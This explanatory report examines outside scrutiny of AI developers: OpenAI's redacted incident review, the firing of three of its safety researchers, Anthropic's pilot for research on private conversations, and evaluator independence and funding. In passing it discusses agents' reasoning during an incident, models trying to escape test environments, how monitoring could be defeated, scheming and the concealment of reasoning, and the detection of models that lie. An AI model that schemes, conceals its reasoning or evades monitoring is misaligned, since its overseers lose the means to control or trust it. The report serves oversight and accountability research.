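OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, figures such as the exact length of transcripts, and technical information about how the test environment restarted. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations, so the published version paraphrases some of the others and marks each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers cannot check these paraphrases against the original wording. According to the redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions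 except where the text notes it.

The reviewers also could not take the records with them. After they left, they added some examples from their notes without being able to recheck the transcripts, and they said so in footnotes. In one of these examples, they did not know whether an agent had carried out the act it was considering.

OpenAI sent several rounds of comments between 2 and 24 August. In response, the reviewers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They disclosed these changes only in general terms, so readers cannot tell which passages became milder or whether the changes only made the report more accurate. METR used a better method for its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, which it published in two versions so that readers could see what the company's revisions had changed. Publishing two versions of this report, with the same redactions in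 each, would have shown readers how OpenAI's comments affected it.

The reviewers also disclosed their own incentives. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the reviewers knew that a damaging report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but added that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

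Both statements can be true, since the pressure may have affected the report's emphasis and tone but not its facts. Readers have good reason to rely on the factual findings, whose weaknesses the report describes unusually fully. They have less reason to rely on the reviewers' description of the exercise as "an excellent precedent".

The reviewers' concern about future invitations was reasonable, because OpenAI had no duty to let them in. If METR had insisted on complete control over its text, there might have been no outside report at all. But a company that causes a serious accident benefits from this concern whether or not it asks for gentler treatment. One reader, commenting on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the reviewers. The reader wanted developers to give investigators the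 kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and wanted legislators to consider requiring it if developers refused. With a legal right of access, investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

### The dismissal of three employees

Some evidence about OpenAI's conduct came from its staff. Months before the incident, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A reviewer who reads only the agents' transcripts could easily miss a conversation like this, so reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk.

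On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in connection with an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident.

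Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni said that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see his messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and saw that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source.

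Each researcher described a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said in a post that talking to METR had been his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but only after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it. Wang, whose case did not involve evaluators, said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

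In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It said they had broken clear policies and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It told the US broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

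The public evidence does not show who is right. The two sides agree that the company fired the three after an investigation and that at least two of them used Signal to contact an outside researcher. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it. An employee could break a rule about approved channels without revealing a secret, and a company could enforce such a rule mainly against people it found troublesome. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because they can erase evidence of whether a leak occurred.

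According to Hindustan Times, Korbak had also complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while a research executive wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. This gives some reason to suspect the dismissals were connected with the inquiry, but it does not show that they were. METR declined to comment.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its employees may now be more cautious with reviewers. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders. He is hardly a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable when nobody outside the company knows exactly what the three did wrong. Their letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI could do this without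 discussing the three cases.

### What the law protects

An employee who reports a danger has much more legal protection if they tell a regulator than if they tell a private reviewer. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

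SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives broader protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't have to suspect that anyone has broken the law if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, they must report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with suitable authority. Neither law lists private evaluators as recipients.

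If employees show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Employees who spoke only to METR cannot use that rule. They could argue that the dismissal violated public policy, but they would generally have to identify an existing law that expresses the policy. Federal trade secret law similarly protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected legal violation, but not people who reveal it to an evaluator.

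Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed his concerns about future model designs with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations might count as protected reports if he believed the danger was serious enough, but his messages to Greenblatt probably would not. Korbak had OpenAI's permission to speak to METR, but an employer's permission is weaker than a legal right because the employer sets its limits.

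Constantin reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. A promise would help, but a term in the developer's contract with its evaluator would be easier to enforce, particularly if it let employees sue. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to. Evaluators are already bound to confidentiality, so telling one is less risky for the company than telling a newspaper, though developers would object that an evaluator who works with several companies might carry secrets between them. A secure channel that keeps a record of each conversation would let both sides prove later what an employee had said.

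## Anthropic's pilot of outside research on private conversations

Conversation logs are some of the best evidence of how people use and misuse AI, but they contain customers' private details, whereas the secrets in the Hugging Face inquiry were mostly OpenAI's own. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot in which three outside teams had studied such logs without reading any of them.

The teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. METR later received employee-level access at Anthropic, but even that excluded customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

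### How a question becomes a percentage

The pilot used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, in which Claude answers a fixed set of questions about every conversation in a sample. Each team began by writing its questions, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The Stanford team, for example, had Claude judge how much was at stake in each user's task (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026). The options ranged from "ephemeral", such as drafting personal notes, to "high stakes", such as a regulatory filing, with another option for conversations that had no clear task. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. They could then revise the questions before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions.

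Anthropic then drew a separate random sample of conversations from April and May 2026 for each team, and Claude answered the team's questions about each conversation. All the conversations came from users on Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise customers and developers who build Claude into their own software through its API. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

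For multiple-choice questions, the tool counts Claude's answers. For open-ended ones, Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude names and describes each cluster. The tool drops or merges clusters with too few conversations or users, because someone in a very small group might be identifiable.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description, withheld some, and sent the rest to the research teams with the figures. The teams had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first write-up. Anthropic also released the same results to the public. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* gives the size of the public dataset as 2,077 rows.

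Before the release, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They could not, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic describes no comparable outside test of whether the results were correct.

### What the teams found

| Team | Conversations | Question | Main finding |
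|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 249,834 from the Claude.ai website | What work do people bring to AI, how much control do they keep, and where do things go wrong? | People led the work in 72% of conversations, and 56% of the tasks were consequential or high-stakes |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | How do people feel while using Claude, and how does that relate to its behaviour? | Early results: people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed |
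| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code | How much time do coding agents save, and does this change with newer models? | Early results: newer models appeared to save more time |

In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. METR's estimates of time saved depend on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR found that such guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study. But if Claude guessed double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the savings would still be greatly exaggerated. Comparisons between models would be less affected, as long as Claude made the same error for each model.

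In its announcement, Anthropic overstated one of Stanford's findings by reporting that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. Stanford's 56% figure excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). Readers can catch this mistake because the Stanford team published its figures, but they have no similar way to check whether Claude categorized the conversations correctly.

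### What Anthropic could object to

Anthropic's agreements with the teams let it review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise, the teams could publish findings inconvenient for the company. These terms gave Anthropic less control than the veto it held over METR's reviews of its risk reports that year. Accuracy is probably the easiest of the four grounds to apply too broadly, since a company may sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is a mistake. Anthropic reports that the corrections it requested concerned how the teams described its tool.

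Anthropic had more influence before the teams started writing. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, helped turn their questions into a form the tool could handle, and decided which results to hand over. Anthropic says it did not steer the questions toward flattering answers, and it let the research team running the pilot make the final decision about what to share.

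### What the teams had to take on trust

The researchers had to trust that Anthropic had drawn the samples at random, that Claude had classified the conversations correctly, and that nobody had filtered out anything important. They had no second set of records to compare with their samples, whereas the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident could at least estimate how many transcripts were missing.

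The exclusions also limit what the results can show. Someone who planned to misuse Claude Code might well have refused to share their data, which would have kept them out of METR's sample. The pilot provides no evidence about customers who use Claude through the API.

Accounts of the filtering differ. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that revealed misuse, withheld only those describing how users got around its safeguards, and told the teams the reason for each cut. The clusters it altered or removed covered 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. Anthropic also dropped one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

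Shao and colleagues, however, write that before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Both accounts may refer to the same cuts. If Anthropic withheld only methods of evasion, most of the misuse is still in the results. But if it removed every conversation that broke its rules, readers can learn almost nothing about misuse from the results.

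The evidence for the classifier's accuracy is also weak. The Stanford team checked each question on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers at first matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time, so the team reworded the questions until all the answers matched. A classifier that is right 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts. Because the researchers adjusted the questions to fit those ten conversations, a perfect score on them is even weaker evidence than a perfect score on new ones.

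The team could not repeat the check on Claude conversations. WildChat has more casual and creative chats than the Claude data, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. METR could check its data more directly in an earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A researcher read 100 messages that the analysis had treated as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes.

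Classification errors can also make Anthropic look worse than it should. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. In Anthropic's example, ordinary legal guidance ends up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

### What finding no cases would prove

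A reviewer might ask whether Claude ever gave a user working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Suppose Claude checks 250,000 randomly drawn conversations and finds no case. If the true rate is p, the chance that the sample contains no cases is (1 − p)^250,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/250,000, or 1.2 per 100,000, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. If people had 100 million conversations with Claude in the period sampled, there could still have been up to about 1,200 cases.

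This calculation assumes that Claude recognises every case. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to 2.4 per 100,000, or 2,400 cases.

Filtering weakens the bound much more. If the company removed 5% of conversations before drawing the sample, every case could have been among them, so the upper bound would rise to about 5,000 per 100,000. If the company chose the sample itself, there would be no valid bound, because it could have picked 250,000 harmless conversations whatever the true rate was.

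The tool's privacy threshold can also hide rare harms. Suppose it hides any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. If the results show no cluster about pathogens, the sample could still contain up to 49 such conversations, and the upper bound on their rate would be about 25 per 100,000. For rare and severe harms, a reviewer would need an exact count, even if it is zero.

If Claude wrongly flags one conversation in every 1,000, the reviewer gets about 250 false alarms and cannot read the flagged conversations to tell which are real cases.

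### Whether more data can replace access

One response to these doubts is to ask for a larger sample. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far extra data or computing power can make up for limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was, and how much of the model's internal workings it could see.

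In one test, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose these false answers to be hard to detect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of the auditor's size or the number of queries. They did better when they could also see the model's raw score and internal layers.

Extra data helped the auditors much more when they estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals added little because the outputs already contained the information the auditors needed.

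Researchers tested how well auditors could detect when language models were lying, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and the layer. But even with the most data and access, auditors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

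These experiments used small classifiers and openly available language models, and none sampled customers' conversations, but the comparison is still useful. Stanford's percentages are averages over many conversations, so a larger sample makes them more precise. Checking whether Anthropic supplied the right conversations is more like detecting a swapped answer. With 2.5 million conversations instead of 250,000, the upper bound in the pathogen example would fall from 1.2 to 0.12 per 100,000, but the reviewer would know no more about whether someone had filtered the sample.

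### Checks that do not require reading everyone's conversations

A reviewer could test the classifier by writing 100 fake conversations that contain the harm and having someone mix them into the sample. If Claude flagged 50 of them, the reviewer could estimate that it catches between about 40% and 60% of such cases. If it catches only 40%, the upper bound in the pathogen example would be about 3 per 100,000. But the fake conversations may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

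The fake conversations have to be added to the sample after the company draws it. If the reviewer typed them into Claude instead, a sample of 250,000 from 100 million conversations would have a 78% chance of including none of the 100 fakes. A third party, such as the privacy team at Imperial, could add them without telling the staff who run the classifier which ones were fake.

The reviewer could prevent the company from choosing convenient conversations by keeping the sample unknown until it is too late to change the data. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint of its full list of conversations, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. A random number drawn in public would then determine the sample. The company could still leave conversations off the original list, so the reviewer would need to compare the list's length with billing or server records.

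A second team could also rerun the analysis on Anthropic's own computers, putting the same questions to a different company's model if Anthropic could run one there. The team should compare counts from multiple-choice questions, because two runs of Anthropic's tool on the same data produce different clusters. Other records can also help check a model's labels. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of code changes and found that the two agreed more than 90% of the time.

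If the two models disagreed, somebody would have to read some of the conversations to find out which was right. Anthropic could ask users for permission to show their conversations to an outsider bound by confidentiality, although people who agree may differ from those who misuse Claude. Anthropic already found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided whether it can expand it. Planted cases are probably the best check to add first, because the reviewer can learn how often the classifier fails without anyone reading a real customer's conversation.

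## The rules evaluators propose for themselves, and who pays them

Anthropic agreed one set of terms with the teams in its conversation pilot and a stricter set with METR for its risk reports. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts that the public seldom sees. Developers can also influence a review's timing, scope and publication. Evaluators have responded by proposing standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient reviewer and would help readers notice when a review fell short. But many of the people proposing them work for organisations that would carry out the reviews.

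### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had publicly endorsed placing outside evaluators on their premises. The letter sets five conditions, covering independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, retaliation and access. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the algorithmic bias researcher Joy Buolamwini, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all evaluate models.

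To count as independent, an evaluator must keep full editorial control over its work, disclose its conflicts of interest, and take steps to reduce them. No frontier AI company may own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. These rules would still allow the developer to pay a flat fee, even though the hope of another contract gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

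Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. A developer could remove material from a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These limits would end the veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews, but they leave open who decides whether an interest is critical. Someone other than the company should probably check, because METR once found that Anthropic had cited intellectual property for a passage that contained none.

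Evaluators would also have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. At OpenAI, this could help the Safety and Security Committee, which depends largely on the company's staff to tell it about problems.

The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with relevant staff. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties, so evaluators probably still couldn't read people's conversations with Claude.

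The condition on retaliation would protect evaluators from hostile lawsuits and keep their funding in place after an unflattering finding, but it would not protect the employees who talk to them. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, two weeks after the letter appeared, shows why this omission matters. Staff who think the company can punish them will tell an evaluator little, even if the evaluator is protected.

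### The AEF-1 checklist

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes a checklist where evaluators report the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and SecureBio have adopted it too.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, used the AEF-1 standard to disclose how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to five business days before the release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit five days but received only four. Readers of this disclosure know to expect less from the results.

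But the disclosure did not get SecureBio any more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator can refuse poor terms, but the company can then release the model without that evaluation or find someone less demanding. A voluntary standard would have more force if most evaluators refused to work below it, or if insurers and investors disregarded reviews that did not meet it.

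*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes similar disclosures, based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation. Reports would state who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed their work. Deciding what should happen when the disclosures reveal problems seems harder than deciding what to disclose.

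### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

A reader who learns that an evaluator had four days still has to work out what testing can establish in that time. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clearer. The levels range from short audits of one system to continuous checks that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor.

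| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Whether the company's wider practices support its claims, with some facts still taken on trust |
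| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Broader and firmer findings about the company, but without ruling out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | That the company has not misled the auditor about anything that would matter to the findings |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

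Suppose a developer claims that it would notice any model trying to leave its test environment. An auditor at AAL-1 could try to defeat one system's monitoring and report how often it raised an alarm. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read incident records and interview staff to find out whether the company monitors its internal models in the same way and acts on the alarms. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the company had kept a serious escape out of those records.

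METR's Frontier Risk Report had some features of AAL-2, since it covered whole companies and systems they used only internally. But METR still assumes in its reviews that the company is reasonably honest, as it acknowledged about its 2025 review. If each report had a label such as AAL-1 or AAL-2 on the front, readers could see this without searching the footnotes.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them stopped being true, for example because the developer had changed the model. This matters because AI companies may release new models in quick succession.

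Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It proposes what it calls a training-run assessment. A reviewer would examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards the developer used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Outsiders could either do the whole assessment or verify the developer's own safety claims.

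Working from claims gives the reviewer something definite to check. If a developer says it never rewarded a model for concealing its reasoning, the training records may show that it did. But this approach has the same weakness as METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments, because the developer decides what to claim. Apollo plans to carry out training-run assessments itself.

### How independent the evaluators are

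A reviewer with excellent access could still be too close to the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post of 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that this is true of the Forum's members. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

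One of his examples is Page Hedley, who signed the Forum's letter. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, before co-founding the standards organisation Guidelight.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to write down any conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applied this test and thinks the outsider would. He suggests that people would not accept evaluators of BP and Shell who were funded by a charity with similar ties to the oil industry.

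His map shows connections, but not that any of them changed a finding. Still, people who cannot see the evidence have to judge a reviewer partly by such connections, and other reporting supports his view that they are close. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation ended. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

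The usual defence is that the field is tiny. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. The field's size is a good reason not to exclude everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but a weaker reason to let them assess their former employer a few months after leaving.

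### Gaps in AEF-1

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which is roughly 19 pages long. He read it and was unimpressed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted on 3 December, compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and lists what it misses.

His clearest example is the question on employment. Evaluators must state whether any staff on the project "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting to hear about a job there can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

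Bak-Coleman found cases where this made a difference. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's checklist for the report does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included the same model.

In METR's November study of Anthropic, METR answered no to the checklist's employment question while one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The answer was literally correct, and METR had not hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also generally requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which surely include a possible job with the company. The checklist is therefore narrower than the standard it is supposed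 to apply, and an evaluator less forthcoming than METR could complete it and still leave readers with a false impression.

AEF-1 also bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example illustrates a gap in the rule and is not evidence of interference. Extending the ban to competitors would easily close the gap.

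He also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones and publish their answers. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and Bak-Coleman expects critics to point this out. These donors no longer profit personally, but a charity that keeps the shares will have more money to give away when the company does well.

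The objection that evaluators depend on companies for future access is the hardest to answer with a checklist. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee said that because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR has disclosed this pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences METR would have written differently without it. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure.

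Other conflicts have more practical remedies. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if it thinks they have a financial interest in the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant commercial tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. This last rule would suit a small field, because a former OpenAI engineer could explain the company's logs to other reviewers without voting on the findings.

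### Who should pay

Evaluators compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world. "The problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Each source of funding can bias a review in a different direction.

| Who pays | Likely bias | What could reduce it |
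|---|---|---|
| The developer | Leniency, because the evaluator wants to be hired again | A neutral body that chooses the evaluator |
| Philanthropists | More attention to the risks that donors worry about, and possible caution about companies they own shares in | Many donors, long grants and published holdings |
| A levy or pooled fund | Deference to whoever runs the fund, and to large contributors if they can withdraw | Compulsory payments and a board with members from outside the industry |
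| Government | Deference to current policy, such as attracting AI investment | Budgets that last several years and freedom to publish without ministers' approval |

METR relies mainly on philanthropy. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, several funds that pool smaller donors' money, and wealthy individuals. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free computing from them.

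This variety should make it easier for METR to survive the loss of any one donor. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the rule as worded does not cover investors or former employees who kept their shares. Schmidt Sciences, for example, was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and METR assessed Google in its Frontier Risk Report. There is no sign that the foundation influenced the assessment. But Bak-Coleman has this kind of connection in mind, and readers of the report would notice it only if they knew who Schmidt is.

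Refusing developers' money makes it harder for an evaluator to offer competitive salaries. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR has to compete on pay with the developers it assesses because it needs people who might otherwise work for them. An evaluator that must match those salaries without taking companies' money will probably need some very rich donors, and many people that rich made their money in technology.

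Other evaluators depend on fewer funders. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a field in which one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), dominates. It had given Redwood Research, for example, about $25 million over the years. An organisation that relies on a few large grants can lose most of its income from one year to the next. Such a funder would not have to ask for a particular result, because researchers know what it cares about and are likely to propose work it will pay for.

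Developers also fund people who write rules for reviewers. Google supported *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), in which RUSI, a British defence think tank, set out how developers could give outsiders access safely. RUSI notes that the views are not necessarily Google's. A company that expects to face reviewers has an interest in how much they may see, though its funding does not make the advice wrong.

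The most promising proposals have developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system. Since they would have no say in the assignments, they could not deny an auditor its next job for giving a harsh verdict.

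The weakness is that companies would have to opt in, so one that expected a bad result could stay out, much as the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn. A compulsory fee would fix this but would need more political support. The clearinghouse would also have to resist pressure from the government that oversaw it. The paper proposing the clearinghouse warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.

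Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit manage a pooled fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Its model is TÜV, the German inspection organisations that grew out of efforts to prevent steam boiler explosions. A nonprofit would be less exposed to day-to-day politics than a federal clearinghouse, but it would have less power to make companies pay. Its board would also need members whom the contributors could not remove.

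Direct government funding avoids dependence on the companies but not on politicians. It also seems unlikely in the United States for now, since the White House prefers the industry to police itself, as Curi reported.

### Whom the evaluators represent

METR's president, Chris Painter, has described METR as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In Pitkin's terms, Painter is saying whose interests METR means to serve, but his statement gives the public no way to dismiss its staff or overrule its choices. METR is accountable in a weaker sense, because it explains its reasoning in public and its reputation would suffer if it were badly wrong. But the only outsiders who chose it for this role are the developers that gave it access.

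Critics have begun to use this against evaluators. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacks what the group sees as a new censorship industry. It calls evaluators "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and cites as evidence the METR chief executive's support for open borders.

Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether a log shows that a model broke into a server. Answering that question takes only competence, and other experts can check the answer if they see the log. Her values would matter much more if METR also decided how much risk everyone else should accept, which is a political question. Evaluators would be less exposed to such attacks if their reports separated expert findings from decisions about acceptable risk.

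Evaluators cannot keep values out of their work entirely, because someone has to decide what to test. An evaluator with limited staff may study whether models could escape human control but not whether they treat job applicants fairly. Both are reasonable subjects, but donors and researchers who worry most about extinction will tend to choose the first. People who have lost work to AI, or whose children confide in chatbots, might choose other subjects.

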